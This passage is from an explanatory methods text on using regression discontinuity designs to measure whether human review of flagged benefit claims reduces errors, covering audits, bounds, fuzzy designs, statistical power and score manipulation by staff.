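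The bias goes the other way if the agency treats the reviewer's decision as the truth. It then records all ten refused claims as invalid and credits review with correcting ten errors and introducing none. This measure cannot detect wrongful refusals. But O'Rourke (2025) reports in *Workers Denied* that government audits found between 9% and 19% of US unemployment benefit denials over the previous ten years to be improper.

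### Comparing only the refused claims

An agency that knows which claims are valid can still draw the wrong conclusion if it looks only at refusals. This is tempting when caseworkers decide claims on both sides of the cutoff and the cutoff only adds a flag, because both sides then have refusals to compare. The figures below are per 100 claims, of which 20 are invalid.

| | Just below 70, no flag | Just above 70, flag |
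|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims refused | 4 | 9 |
| Valid claims refused | 1 | 3 |
| Invalid claims paid | 16 | 11 |
| Total errors | 17 | 14 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 20% | 25% |

The flag reduces total errors by three, yet a larger share of refusals is wrong. Caseworkers refuse only the most obvious cases without the flag but also refuse less obvious ones with it, so the two groups of refused claims aren't comparable. That share can also fall while decisions get worse. If the flag made caseworkers so cautious that they refused only two claims, both invalid, none of the refusals would be wrong, but total errors would rise to 18.

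Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure the quality of life of patients who survive a treatment. If a drug keeps very sick people alive, the survivors may be in worse health on average even though the drug made nobody sicker. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* therefore defines the effect only for patients who would survive with or without the treatment. The equivalent group at the agency would be claims that caseworkers would refuse with or without a flag. Nobody can identify these claims individually, because each claim is observed either with a flag or without one, never both.

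### Finding out the truth, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to use an outcome that is recorded for every claimant, whatever the decision. The agency could check refused claims against payroll records too. It would need permission to use the data of people it no longer pays, and the records would have to be accurate. According to O'Rourke, past earnings were correct for only half of the paid claims that auditors checked in Georgia, compared with more than 85% nationally. Rent arrears are also available for everyone, but they measure how claimants fared, and a wrongly refused claimant with savings may never fall behind on rent.

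A more direct approach is to re-audit a random sample of claims on both sides of the cutoff. The auditors should not know the score or the reviewer's decision, because they may defer to either one. US states already audit random samples of paid and denied unemployment claims every week, though not around a risk-score cutoff. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* sets the samples at 360 paid claims a year in the ten states with the smallest workloads and 480 elsewhere, plus 150 for each of three kinds of denial.

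Samples of that size would be rather small for a cutoff study. If the agency audited 480 claims on each side of 70 and found that errors fell from 20% to 14%, the 95% interval for the fall would run from about 1.3 to 10.7 percentage points. That interval is for a simple comparison of the two groups, and fitting a line on each side would widen it. Auditing only claims near the cutoff makes the best use of the budget, but the agency would learn little about errors elsewhere.

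The unemployment audits also show that paid and refused claims are hard to judge by the same standard. Investigators examine everything that might make a payment wrong, but for a denial they examine only the issue on which the state denied the claim. They did not interview the claimant in 19% of completed audits of paid claims, compared with between 41% and 56% for the three kinds of denial. If a cutoff changes the share of claims refused, it therefore changes how much the auditors know, and some of the jump in measured errors may come from this difference in auditing. The audits are also not blind, since investigators have the original case file and need to know the reason for a denial.

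The auditors also need a definition of an error. In California in 2023, they found some error in 97.45% of denials for insufficient past earnings or hours, but only 25.58% of those denials were improper. Most of the others involved a procedural mistake, such as failing to check a claimant's more recent wages, but the claimant wasn't entitled to benefits anyway. An analyst who counted every procedural mistake as a wrong decision would find almost no correct denials for reviewers to preserve.

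Audits also burden claimants. According to WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit* page, failing to respond fully can interrupt a person's benefits. An agency that also wants to measure the effect of review on rent arrears should either measure arrears among claimants it hasn't audited or delay the audits until the six months are over.

Appeals take the analyst much less work, because an independent tribunal has already examined the claim. Researchers can do something similar on Wikipedia by checking whether other editors reverse a revert. But people whose claims were paid don't appeal, so a tribunal finds wrong refusals and almost never finds wrong payments. Claims scoring below 70 are paid automatically, so they produce no refusals to overturn. If one of the two wrongly refused claimants above 70 appeals and wins, overturned decisions rise from zero to one per 100 claims, even though total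 errors fall by six. Whether people appeal also depends on their money, their time and how well the refusal letter explains their rights. The tribunal is less independent if it mainly reads the reviewer's notes.

### Bounds when some outcomes stay unknown

When some outcomes remain missing, the analyst can calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even a few missing outcomes can matter. Suppose the payroll check fails for a handful of the claims that the agency pays:

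| Per 100 claims | Just below 70 | Just above 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0 | 10 |
| Paid, found invalid | 19 | 11 |
| Paid, found valid | 76 | 75 |
| Paid, validity unknown | 5 | 4 |

If all the unknown claims below 70 are valid and all those above are invalid, wrong payments fall from 19 to 15. Reviewers refused ten claims, so in this case they corrected four errors and introduced six. At the other extreme, wrong payments fall by enough for all ten refusals to be correct. Review could therefore have reduced total errors by as many as ten or increased them by as many as two, before allowing for sampling error.

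For bail, such bounds can be very wide. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. This range covers the two extreme assumptions, that none of the detained defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if released, and that all of them would have. The paper's estimate of 90% relies on further assumptions and on the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges.

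Arnold and colleagues imagine a judge who releases nearly everyone. This judge's cases would have hardly any missing outcomes, and random assignment would make them representative of all cases. Real judges are stricter, so researchers plot misconduct among released defendants against each judge's release rate and extend the line to a release rate of 100%. In New York City the average release rate was 73%, so the result depends partly on the shape of the line beyond most judges' release rates.

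Another option is to assume that refused and paid claims with the same recorded facts are equally likely to be valid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers when this assumption holds, but only partial answers when decision-makers see more than the records show.

Bounds can also help with outcomes that are recorded only for paid claims. Suppose the agency wants to know whether talking to a reviewer helps people find work, but it tracks employment only while it is paying them. Just below the cutoff it pays all 100 claimants, and 40 find work within six months. Just above it pays 90, of whom 39, or 43.3%, find work. The right comparison group for these 90 is the 90 claimants below the cutoff whom reviewers would also have paid. The other ten below the cutoff could include anywhere from zero to ten of the 40 who found work,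 so between 30 and 40 of the comparison group did, or 33.3% to 44.4%. The effect of review on these claimants is therefore between −1.1 and +10 percentage points.

These bounds work because review can only remove claimants from the paid group. *Regression Discontinuity Designs With Sample Selection* (Dong, 2019) derives similar bounds for cutoff studies and applies them to academic probation, which can affect both whether students finish college and their final grades.

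### When the outcome is something staff do

Hospitals often measure deterioration by what staff do about it, such as calling an emergency team or moving a patient to intensive care. These outcomes are ambiguous if the score triggers an alert that prompts staff to respond, as in Stanford's alert for deteriorating patients. If transfers rise from six to eight per 100 patients at the threshold, the alert may have helped two patients reach intensive care in time, or led staff to move two who would have recovered on the ward. A fall in transfers could mean that early treatment worked, or that doctors already at the bedside saw no need to move anyone.

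*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the wider problem that human decisions can affect both the outcome an institution cares about and the proxy it measures instead. In child welfare, for instance, foster care placement may serve as a proxy for danger to a child, but officials decide on placements, and only after someone has chosen to investigate the family.

Death is less ambiguous because staff don't decide whether to record it, but it is usually rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 2% to 1.5%, a hospital would need nearly 11,000 patients on each side of the threshold, even for a simple comparison. Blood pressure and other vital signs are available for far more patients. However, an alert may lead nurses to take readings more often, which makes them more likely to catch a bad one. The analyst would have to compare readings taken at the same times for everyone,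 such as six and twelve hours after the score.

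## What if staff do not follow the cutoff rule?

Staff seldom follow a cutoff rule exactly, although most of the calculations so far assumed that the agency reviews every claim scoring 70 or above and no claim below. They may ignore the trigger. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening condition, that raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Clinicians who get that many alerts may stop opening them. Front-line staff may also disregard an algorithm because they disagree with the reform it belongs to.

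Other staff open the flagged files but barely read them. A reviewer with sixty claims to check in one afternoon can mark them all "reviewed" after only a glance. Staff also review some claims below the cutoff, such as one that scored 64 but gave a caseworker a hunch. The same thing happens at Facebook, where software hides or deletes comments whose score for violence or incitement passes a threshold. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) notes that Facebook may also remove a comment below the threshold after users report it, and that other systems may exempt a comment above it.

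Exemptions are easy to handle if they follow a recorded rule. If the agency never reviews pensioners' claims, the analyst can leave pensioners out on both sides of the cutoff score of 70, because a claimant's age was settled before the agency scored the claim. Leaving out the claims that staff chose to skip is much riskier.

### Dividing by the first stage

Suppose staff review 80% of claims just above 70 and 10% of claims just below. The first stage, meaning the jump in the share of claims actually reviewed, is 70 percentage points. Suppose also that the error rate is 17% just below the cutoff and 12.8% just above, a fall of 4.2 points. The fuzzy estimate divides the jump in the outcome by the first stage, which gives $4.2/0.7=6$ points per review. In general, with $R_i$ equal to one if someone reviews claim $i$ and zero otherwise,

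$$\theta=\frac{\lim_{x\downarrow 70}E[Y_i\mid X_i=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow 70}E[Y_i\mid X_i=x]}{\lim_{x\downarrow 70}E[R_i\mid X_i=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow 70}E[R_i\mid X_i=x]}$$

The analyst estimates the numerator and the denominator as before, by fitting a line on each side of the cutoff. In a sharp design, the denominator equals one, so dividing by it doesn't change the estimate.

To see why the division works, sort the claims at the cutoff by what staff would do with them on each side. Compliers are claims that staff review if they fall above 70 and leave alone if they fall below. Staff review always-takers on either side, perhaps because something in the file looks odd, and never-takers on neither. Among 1,000 claims, the groups might look like this:

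| Group | Claims | Errors if just below 70 | Errors if just above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Never-takers | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Compliers | 700 | 140 | 98 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 170 | 128 |

Crossing the cutoff changes nothing for always-takers and never-takers, so all 42 avoided errors come from the 700 compliers. Their error rate falls from 20% to 14%, which is the six-point effect.

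The same calculation applies to overrides. If the override rate rises by seven percentage points at the cutoff, reviewers override $7/0.7=10\%$ of the compliers' claims. With a 10% override rate and a six-point fall in errors, the equations for corrected and introduced errors give eight corrections and two new errors per 100 compliers.

A reviewed claim at 71 might be a complier or an always-taker, so the analyst can't identify individual compliers. But the analyst can describe them as a group by subtraction, because every reviewed claim just below 70 is an always-taker and every unreviewed claim just above it is a never-taker. For example, the 800 reviewed claims just above the cutoff contain 118 errors. The analyst can tell from the reviewed claims just below the cutoff that 20 of these errors belong to always-takers, which leaves 98 for the compliers. Similar arithmetic gives the compliers'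 average age or household size.

Dropping every claim for which staff broke the rule understates the effect of review. It leaves 800 reviewed claims above the cutoff, with an error rate of 14.75%, and 900 unreviewed claims below it, with a rate of 16.7%. The apparent effect is then 1.9 points, less than a third of the true effect for compliers. This happens because the reviewed group still includes suspicious claims that caseworkers would have reviewed on either side of the cutoff, and the unreviewed group still includes easy claims that they would have skipped on either side. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed claims just above 70 is even worse. Their error rates are 14.75% and 5%, so review would wrongly appear to cause errors.

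Oldenburg and colleagues found a version of this mistake in a published study of telephone counselling for people at high risk of metabolic syndrome. Some people in the high-risk group did not take the counselling, and the study left them out when it compared that group with the control group. People who agree to be counselled may also look after their health better in other ways.

### Two assumptions about what staff do

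The 4.2-point fall needs only the continuity assumption. Reading the six points as the effect of a review on compliers takes two more.

Monotonicity means that there are no claims that staff would review just below 70 but skip just above it. Such claims are called defiers, and an agency could easily have some. For example, a caseworker who is good at spotting forged payslips might choose to review a claim that scored 69.9. If the same claim had scored 70.1, she would have left it to the review team, which has a backlog and would never have got to it.

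Suppose 75% of claims are compliers, 5% are defiers, 5% are always-takers and the rest are never-takers. Staff still review 80% of claims above the cutoff and 10% below, so the review rates don't reveal the defiers. Suppose also that review prevents six errors per 100 compliers but 30 per 100 defiers, because the caseworker's hunches are good. The error rate falls by $0.75\times 6-0.05\times 30=3$ percentage points at the cutoff. Dividing by the 0.7 difference in review rates gives an estimate of 4.3 errors prevented per 100 reviews, which is lower than the effect in either group. The estimate would be right despite the defiers if review were equally effective in both groups, but claims that experienced staff choose by hand are probably not typical.

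The other assumption, the exclusion restriction, is that crossing the cutoff affects errors only by changing whether someone reviews the claim. It fails if the payments team holds every flagged claim until a payroll check comes back, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. If those checks stop one wrong payment per 100 claims, review accounts for only 3.2 of the 4.2 points, and its effect is 4.6 points rather than 6. The bias is larger when the first stage is smaller, so a one-point side effect of the flag adds 1.4 points to the estimate when the first stage is 0.7 and 10 points when it is 0.1.

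A flag can also change reviews that would have happened anyway. A reviewer who picks out a claim scored 69 has decided to spend time on it, while the same claim scored 71 may arrive as the fortieth file in a queue. Errors among always-takers then differ on the two sides of the cutoff and no longer cancel out.

The estimate also depends on what the agency's log counts as a review. Suppose the log records 80 reviews per 100 claims above the cutoff and ten below it, but staff read the file in only 40 of the 80 and in all ten below. The share of claims whose files were read then jumps by 30 percentage points at the cutoff, not 70. If reviews without reading the file prevent no errors, reviews that include reading it prevent $4.2/0.3=14$ errors per 100 claims reviewed this way. If the other reviews also prevent errors, counting only those in which staff read the file will overstate the effect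 of reading it.

One way around this is to measure the amount of review. The treatment in a fuzzy design need not be a yes-or-no variable, as Feir, Lemieux and Marmer (2016) note in *Weak Identification in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs*. If the average time spent on a claim rises from three minutes to 24 at the cutoff, the ratio is 0.2 points per minute. That is an average, and reviewers probably catch more errors in the first ten minutes than in the next ten.

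An analyst can't prove either assumption, but the data can contradict them. Arai, Hsu and colleagues build a test from inequalities that must hold at the cutoff in *Testing identifying assumptions in fuzzy regression discontinuity designs*. If there are no defiers and the flag does nothing by itself, every unreviewed claim just above 70 would also have gone unreviewed just below, with the same result. So unreviewed errors can't be more common above the cutoff than below. The table shows ten above and 150 below. If the agency found 160 above, either staff are skipping flagged claims they would otherwise have examined, the flag itself is causing errors, or the claims on the two sides differ to begin with.

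Passing the test is weak evidence that there are no defiers when there are many compliers. When the compliers leave the unreviewed group at the cutoff, that group's error count falls by 140, which would hide the effect of a few dozen defiers. Asking the caseworkers how they choose files may reveal more.

### The effect of the rule and the effect of a review

If the agency is deciding whether to keep the rule, it needs the undivided 4.2 points. This is the effect of the rule as staff practise it, including the ignored flags, the clicks and the payroll hold, and estimating it requires neither monotonicity nor the exclusion restriction. Medical researchers call it the intention-to-treat effect, and Oldenburg and colleagues explain that policymakers often care about it most. For example, a health ministry choosing the immune-cell count at which patients qualify for HIV treatment wants to know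 how qualifying affects patients near that count, including those who won't start treatment. At the benefits agency, the rule produces 700 extra reviews and 42 fewer errors per 1,000 claims, or about 17 extra reviews for each error avoided.

The ratio is more useful for diagnosing a disappointing result. Suppose errors fall by 4.2 points at the agency's northern office, where the first stage is 70 points, and by only 2.1 points at its southern office, where the first stage is 35. Dividing each drop by its first stage shows that both offices avoid six errors per 100 reviews, so the southern office needs to get more of its flagged claims reviewed rather than retrain its reviewers.

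Reviewing every flagged claim would lower the error rate by less than six points. The six-point estimate applies to compliers, and the claims that staff now skip are never-takers. In the table, the 200 never-takers contain only ten errors, so even flawless reviews of all of them would increase the fall in the error rate from 4.2 points to only 5.2. Real reviewers would also refuse some valid claims. Staff were mostly right to skip the never-takers. If the never-takers had contained 60 errors, the agency would have much more reason to enforce the rule.

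A study should therefore report the undivided jump, the first stage and the ratio together. One of the epidemiological studies that Oldenburg and colleagues reviewed, on vaccination against human papillomavirus, reported both the undivided effect and the effect on compliers but didn't discuss the extra assumptions behind the second estimate.

### When the cutoff barely changes who gets reviewed

Suppose staff largely ignore the flag, and the share of claims reviewed rises only from 10% to 15% at the cutoff. If review still prevents six errors per 100 claims reviewed, the error rate falls by 0.3 points. An estimate of that fall could easily be off by a point, and dividing by the 5-point rise in reviews would turn that into a 20-point error in the estimated effect per review. That rise, the first stage, is also an estimate. If the true rise could be one point or zero, the effect per review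 could be almost anything.

Economists judge the strength of a first stage by its F-statistic, which is the square of the ratio of the estimated first stage to its standard error. Feir and colleagues show that an F-statistic of 10, which many treat as the threshold for safety, is too low in a fuzzy cutoff design. At around that value, a two-sided test that should wrongly reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time can do so 13.6% of the time. Keeping that rate below 5.5% requires an F-statistic above 93, which means a first stage nearly ten times its standard error. They also checked a sample of influential applied articles, and about half of those that reported enough information had a weak first stage in at least one estimate.

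With 5,000 claims on each side of the cutoff of 70, spread evenly over the scores, the first-stage F-statistic would be about 14 for the five-point jump and over 2,000 for the 70-point jump.

The usual confidence interval goes wrong because it treats the ratio as roughly normal, which is a poor approximation when the bottom of the ratio may be close to zero. Feir and colleagues avoid this by adapting a test that Anderson and Rubin devised in 1949, and so do Noack and Rothe (2019), in *Bias-Aware Inference in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs*. The analyst picks a candidate effect $c$, subtracts $c$ from the outcome of every reviewed claim, and checks whether the adjusted outcome still jumps at the cutoff. Writing $\tau_Y$ for the jump in the outcome and $\tau_R$ for the first stage, the remaining jump is

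$$\tau_Y-c\,\tau_R$$

If a review changes the error rate by −6 points, the remaining jump is $-4.2-(-6\times 0.7)=0$. The confidence set contains every effect $c$ for which the test does not reject a remaining jump of zero. The test doesn't divide by the first stage, so it remains valid when the first stage is small.

When the first stage is strong, the confidence set is an ordinary interval. If the data can't rule out a first stage of zero, the set has no upper or lower limit. It may include every possible effect, or every effect except those in a middle range. The second case occurs when errors clearly jump at the cutoff but the review rate might have risen or fallen slightly, so the effect per review must be large but could have either sign. These sets are hard to summarize, but the usual formula would give a finite interval even when the data contain almost no information about the effect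 of review.

Robust confidence sets aren't always wider than the usual intervals. Feir and colleagues recalculated the intervals in two studies of class size and pupils' achievement. The usual and robust versions differed more when the first stage was weaker, and in a number of cases the robust set was more informative.

Noack and Rothe's version also works when a tool produces only a few distinct scores, and when the analyst drops the claims closest to the cutoff. The analyst has to set limits on how sharply the average outcome and the review rate could bend near 70, and the method then allows for the worst bias possible within those limits. Noack and Rothe recommend trying several limits, since the answer may depend on the choice.

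The usual test of the ratio can be unreliable even when the first stage is strong. Kaliski, Keane and Neal (2025), in *The Power Asymmetry in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs*, simulated 10,000 datasets in which crossing a cutoff raised participation in a programme from zero to about half. The programme had no effect, but people who would have done well anyway were more likely to join. With the standard bias-corrected method, the typical F-statistic was 63 and the test wrongly found an effect in 4.5% of the datasets, close to the intended 5%. But 76% of these false findings were positive, the same direction as the bias in a naive comparison of participants with non-participants. With a method that bounds the bias instead of correcting it, 99.7% of the false findings were positive. The standard error is too small when the estimate is close to the naive one and too large when it is far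 from it.

This matters for human review because reviewers tend to pick out bad claims, which makes review look harmful or useless in a naive comparison. The usual test is therefore less likely to detect a real fall in errors. Kaliski and colleagues recommend judging significance from the undivided jump alone. Under the exclusion restriction, errors can't jump at the cutoff if review has no effect, so a clear jump is evidence that it has one. When the researchers reanalysed a study of how cholera deaths affected rents, the estimate was insignificant on the usual test, but the undivided jump was significant with the bias-corrected method.

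### How many claims a study needs

Poor compliance greatly increases the number of cases a study needs. If the first stage is $\pi$ and a review changes the outcome by $\delta$, the jump at the cutoff is $\pi\delta$. Detecting a jump half as large takes four times as many cases, so the number needed is proportional to $1/\pi^2$. Compared with full compliance, a first stage of 0.7 roughly doubles the number, and one of 0.3 multiplies it by about eleven.

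Suppose the agency wants to detect the six-point effect of a review. By convention it wants an 80% chance of finding the effect with a test at the 5% level. The number of claims it needs on each side of the cutoff is roughly

$$n=D\times\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(\pi\delta)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The variance of the outcome is $\sigma^2$, about 0.14 for an error rate near 17%. The design effect $D$ is the price of fitting lines instead of comparing two averages, because the height of a fitted line is least certain at its end, which is where the cutoff lies. Development Impact's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, a World Bank blog post, gives a design effect of 4 if the scores are spread evenly and 2.75 if they follow a bell curve around the cutoff. With the even spread, the agency needs:

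| First stage | Fall in errors at the cutoff | Claims per side, two averages | Claims per side, fitted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 points | 610 | 2,440 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 points | 1,240 | 4,980 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 points | 6,780 | 27,100 |

At the actual first stage of 0.7, the agency has to establish the truth about nearly 10,000 claims. A large US state samples 930 paid and denied unemployment claims a year for audit, and at that rate the work would take more than ten years. Even with that many claims, the 95% interval around a 4.2-point fall would run from about 1.3 to 7.1 points, or from 1.8 to 10.2 points per review. Overrides take far less work to study, because the agency's log already contains all of them.

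These numbers are probably too low. The design effects come from Schochet's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), which assumes that the outcome follows a straight line with the same slope on both sides of the cutoff and the treatment affects everyone equally. Schochet expects these assumptions to give a lower bound. In *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, Deke and Dragoset used data from four published studies and found that a cutoff design needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students as a randomised trial, mainly because choosing a bandwidth means discarding cases far from the cutoff.

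The agency can avoid some of the extra data collection by auditing only claims inside the bandwidth, but a researcher who has to survey everyone before choosing a bandwidth can't. In an example from Development Impact, a randomised trial of a business grant needs 264 firms, while a cutoff study with a design effect of 9 and a first stage of 0.6 needs 6,568.

An agency with some data of its own doesn't need such rules of thumb. *Power calculations for regression-discontinuity designs* (Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare, 2019) provides software that estimates the bias and variance from existing cases and accounts for the wider bias-corrected intervals. The current version, *rdpower*, can also calculate the smallest effect detectable with a fixed number of cases, which is more useful when the audit budget is already set.

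An agency can also reduce the number of audits it needs by raising the first stage. If the 200 never-takers in the earlier table were all pensioners whom a written rule exempts, leaving pensioners out would raise the first stage from 70 to 87.5 points and reduce the number of audits by about a quarter. The saving would be limited because errors are more common among the remaining claims, which makes their error rate harder to estimate precisely. Getting staff to follow the rule can save even more. An office that raised its first stage from 30 to 70 points would need about 44,000 fewer audits, and giving reviewers enough hours to get through their flagged files would probably cost less than those audits. But if managers only demand that staff close every flagged file, staff will close many of them without a real review, so the recorded first stage will rise while the fall in errors hardly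 changes.

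## Can scores be manipulated or changed by the review itself?

Staff who dislike where the cutoff sends a claim can sometimes change the score instead of breaking the rule. A caseworker who wants a claim at 70.3 paid quickly might re-enter the rent, get 69.8 and let the software pay it. The agency's records would show perfect compliance, but the claims just below 70 would include some that a caseworker had deliberately put there. Economists call a score changed in this way a manipulated running variable. Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020), in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs*, note that the word can suggest wrongdoing, although manipulation can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

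### Who moves cases across the cutoff

People who know the formula can try to change their own scores. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a Colombian poverty score that ran from 0 (poorest) to 100. Municipalities interviewed households, and a computer program calculated the score from their answers. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Families reportedly hid their possessions, or borrowed and lent children.

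Most of the evidence, though, points to local officials rather than families. In records covering about 18 million people, a sharp break in the number of scores appeared exactly at 47, but only after municipal officials learned the formula in the late 1990s. Camacho and Conover also looked for municipalities where many families had almost identical answers in the same month, and 97% of those families scored below 47. The recorded scores usually matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had mostly changed the answers rather than the scores. The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which is consistent with politicians trading eligibility for votes. In national household surveys, where nobody gained from a low score, the distribution was smooth.

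Staff who enter the inputs can manipulate scores more easily. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a European bank whose software rated loan applications from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected any that rated worse than a cutoff. Loan officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change an input and ask for a new rating. They earned bonuses for the volume of loans they made and lost nothing if a borrower defaulted.

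One officer entered a €4,000 loan application from a customer with debts of €23,000, and the rating was one grade too low to pass. The officer then entered a monthly income €50 higher and debts of only €10,000, and the application passed. The officer next tried debts of €19,000, which failed, then went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

Across 242,011 applications, officers asked for more ratings when the first one fell just short of the cutoff. With the cutoff at 11, they averaged 1.93 attempts on applications first rated 11 and 2.76 on those first rated 12. When the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the jump in attempts moved to the new cutoff. Some of the extra attempts may have been honest corrections, but the default rates suggest that many weren't. Among loans accepted at a rating of 11, 10.1% defaulted within a year if the officer had made more than two attempts,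 compared with 7.8% after one or two. The bank's official systems kept only the last rating, but Berg and colleagues could see the earlier attempts because a rarely used risk-management system had stored them all.

Administrators can move the cutoff without changing any scores. This is harmless if they do it for general reasons, as the bank did when it grew worried about the European economy, but it is a problem if they look at the cases first. Suppose each of the benefits agency's offices sets its own cutoff every morning after looking through the day's claims. A manager who notices a doubtful claim at 69.4 sets the cutoff at 69.3. When an analyst pools hundreds of such days, the claims just above the cutoff will include too many that a manager wanted reviewed. A single cutoff for thousands of claims is much safer, because a manager who lowers it to catch one claim also catches dozens of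 others. If head office had a written cutoff of 70, the analyst can use 70 for every office and treat the design as fuzzy, as long as crossing 70 still makes review clearly more likely.

A related problem arises when each office reviews its 50 riskiest claims every day, even though no manager chooses the cutoff. Each office's fiftieth claim is always exactly at its cutoff. *Multi-Cutoff RD Designs with Observations Located at Each Cutoff* (Fort, Ichino and colleagues, 2022) examines this situation. When the offices' data are pooled, a small office contributes as many claims exactly at the cutoff as a large one, but large offices contribute most of the claims near it. The claims at the cutoff therefore come disproportionately from small offices, which may differ from large ones. Comparing claims within each office avoids this problem.

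### Influencing a score and controlling it

People can influence their scores a great deal without invalidating the comparison. Gerard and colleagues give the example of financial aid for students who score above a cutoff on a test. The comparison remains valid if the prospect of aid only makes students study harder, but not if a student who falls short bargains with the teacher for extra points.

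The difference is how precisely someone can choose the final score. The caseworker who sees 70.3 can keep editing until the score falls on the chosen side of 70. Now suppose a charity teaches claimants to send in complete paperwork, which lowers a typical score by five points. The score still depends on accidents such as when an employer files its payroll data, so neither the claimant nor the charity can choose whether it comes out at 69.6 or 70.4. If 30% of the claimants just below 70 had coaching, about 30% of those just above did too.

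Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $w$ stand for a type of claim, such as one from a coached claimant, and let $f(x\mid w)$ be the density of scores among claims of that type, meaning how thickly they lie around the score $x$. The share of claims at $x$ that belong to type $w$ is

$$P(W=w\mid X=x)=\frac{f(x\mid w)\,P(W=w)}{f(x)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the density of all scores. If random noise keeps the density of every type smooth at 70, the mix of types is smooth there as well. Coaching shifts the whole curve for coached claimants to the left but leaves it smooth. A caseworker who can retry until the claim passes creates a break in the curve at exactly 70.

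An agency can therefore protect a future study by limiting retries. If caseworkers see the score only after they submit the inputs, and the system logs any later correction as a new entry, they can still influence scores but will find it hard to aim for a precise value such as 69.9.

### The density test

If people push cases across a cutoff in one direction, there should be too many cases on one side and too few on the other. *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) turned this idea into a formal test. The analyst estimates the density of scores just below and just above the cutoff, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

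McCrary's version starts from a histogram, so the analyst has to choose the width of the bars as well as a bandwidth. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, remove one of these choices. They plot the share of cases with a score at or below each value. This curve climbs steeply where there are many cases and slowly where there are few, so its slope at any point is the density there. On each side of the cutoff they fit a smooth curve to the nearby part of the plot and take its slope at the cutoff. With $\hat f_-$ and $\hat f_+$ as the two estimated densities, the test statistic is

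$$T=\frac{\hat f_+-\hat f_-}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is evidence of a jump.

The test often misses manipulation. Suppose the agency has 100 claims between 69.5 and 70 and 125 between 70 and 70.5. If claims were equally likely to land on either side, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so it would not be significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 and 1,250 claims, the same imbalance would be clearly significant. Gerard and colleagues complain that researchers who get an insignificant result typically proceed as if there were no manipulation.

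Researchers could instead ask how large a jump the data can rule out. Fitzgerald (2024) did this in 45 tests with data from 36 published cutoff studies. In over 44% of the tests, the data couldn't rule out a density 50% higher on one side of the cutoff than on the other.

Even in a huge sample, a perfectly smooth density of scores doesn't prove that the comparison is valid, because movements in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose there are 100 claims on each side of a cutoff of 70, and 20 on each side are invalid. Suspicious caseworkers raise the scores of ten invalid claims above the cutoff to get them reviewed, and an adviser gets the scores of ten valid claims lowered below it to speed up payment. Each side still has 100 claims, but now 10% of those below are invalid and 30% of those above. A balance test might detect this if the claims that moved differ in recorded ways, such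 as household size. A smooth density is reassuring only under restrictions on how people manipulate scores, which Ishihara and Sawada study in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020).

A jump in the density does not prove that the comparison is invalid. If the agency deletes a random half of its records on unreviewed claims to save storage, there will be twice as many claims just above 70 as just below, but the average outcomes will be unaffected. The formula can also make some scores more common than others. The agency can check for this if it kept the scores from the months before it acted on them. If there was already an excess of claims at 70, it probably comes from the formula, because nobody had a reason then to aim for either side.

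### Bounds when some scores are manipulated

Analysts who find a jump in the density can account for it instead of abandoning the study. Gerard and colleagues use the size of the jump to calculate how much manipulation could have changed the result. They separate always-assigned cases, which someone would make sure ended up on a particular side of the cutoff, from potentially assigned cases, which could have landed on either side, as in an ordinary cutoff study.

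Take the 100 claims just below 70 and the 125 just above, and suppose that the excess comes from caseworkers who lift suspicious claims into review. Without them, there should have been about 100 claims on each side. The always-assigned share of the claims just above the cutoff is

$$m=1-\frac{f(70^-)}{f(70^+)}=1-\frac{100}{125}=20\%$$

where $f(70^-)$ and $f(70^+)$ are the densities just below and just above. The share whose scores a caseworker actually changed may be smaller than 20%. Some suspicious claims would have scored above 70 anyway, and the caseworker didn't need to touch them.

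Now suppose that the error rate is 20% just below the cutoff and 14% just above, an apparent reduction of six points. Fourteen percent of 125 claims is 17.5 errors. Nobody knows which 25 of the 125 claims are always-assigned, so the analyst considers the two extremes:

| Errors among the 25 always-assigned claims | Error rate among the other 100 | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|
| All 17.5 | 0% | 20-point reduction |
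| None | 17.5% | 2.5-point reduction |

Review therefore reduced errors by between 2.5 and 20 points. The upper end is implausible because it requires reviewers to make no mistakes on ordinary claims. But even the lower end is above zero, so manipulation can't account for the whole six points.

This result applies to the 100 potentially assigned claims, which matter most for policy. If the agency raised the cutoff to 72, caseworkers would presumably raise the scores of their suspicious claims above 72 instead, so only the potentially assigned claims would stop getting reviewed.

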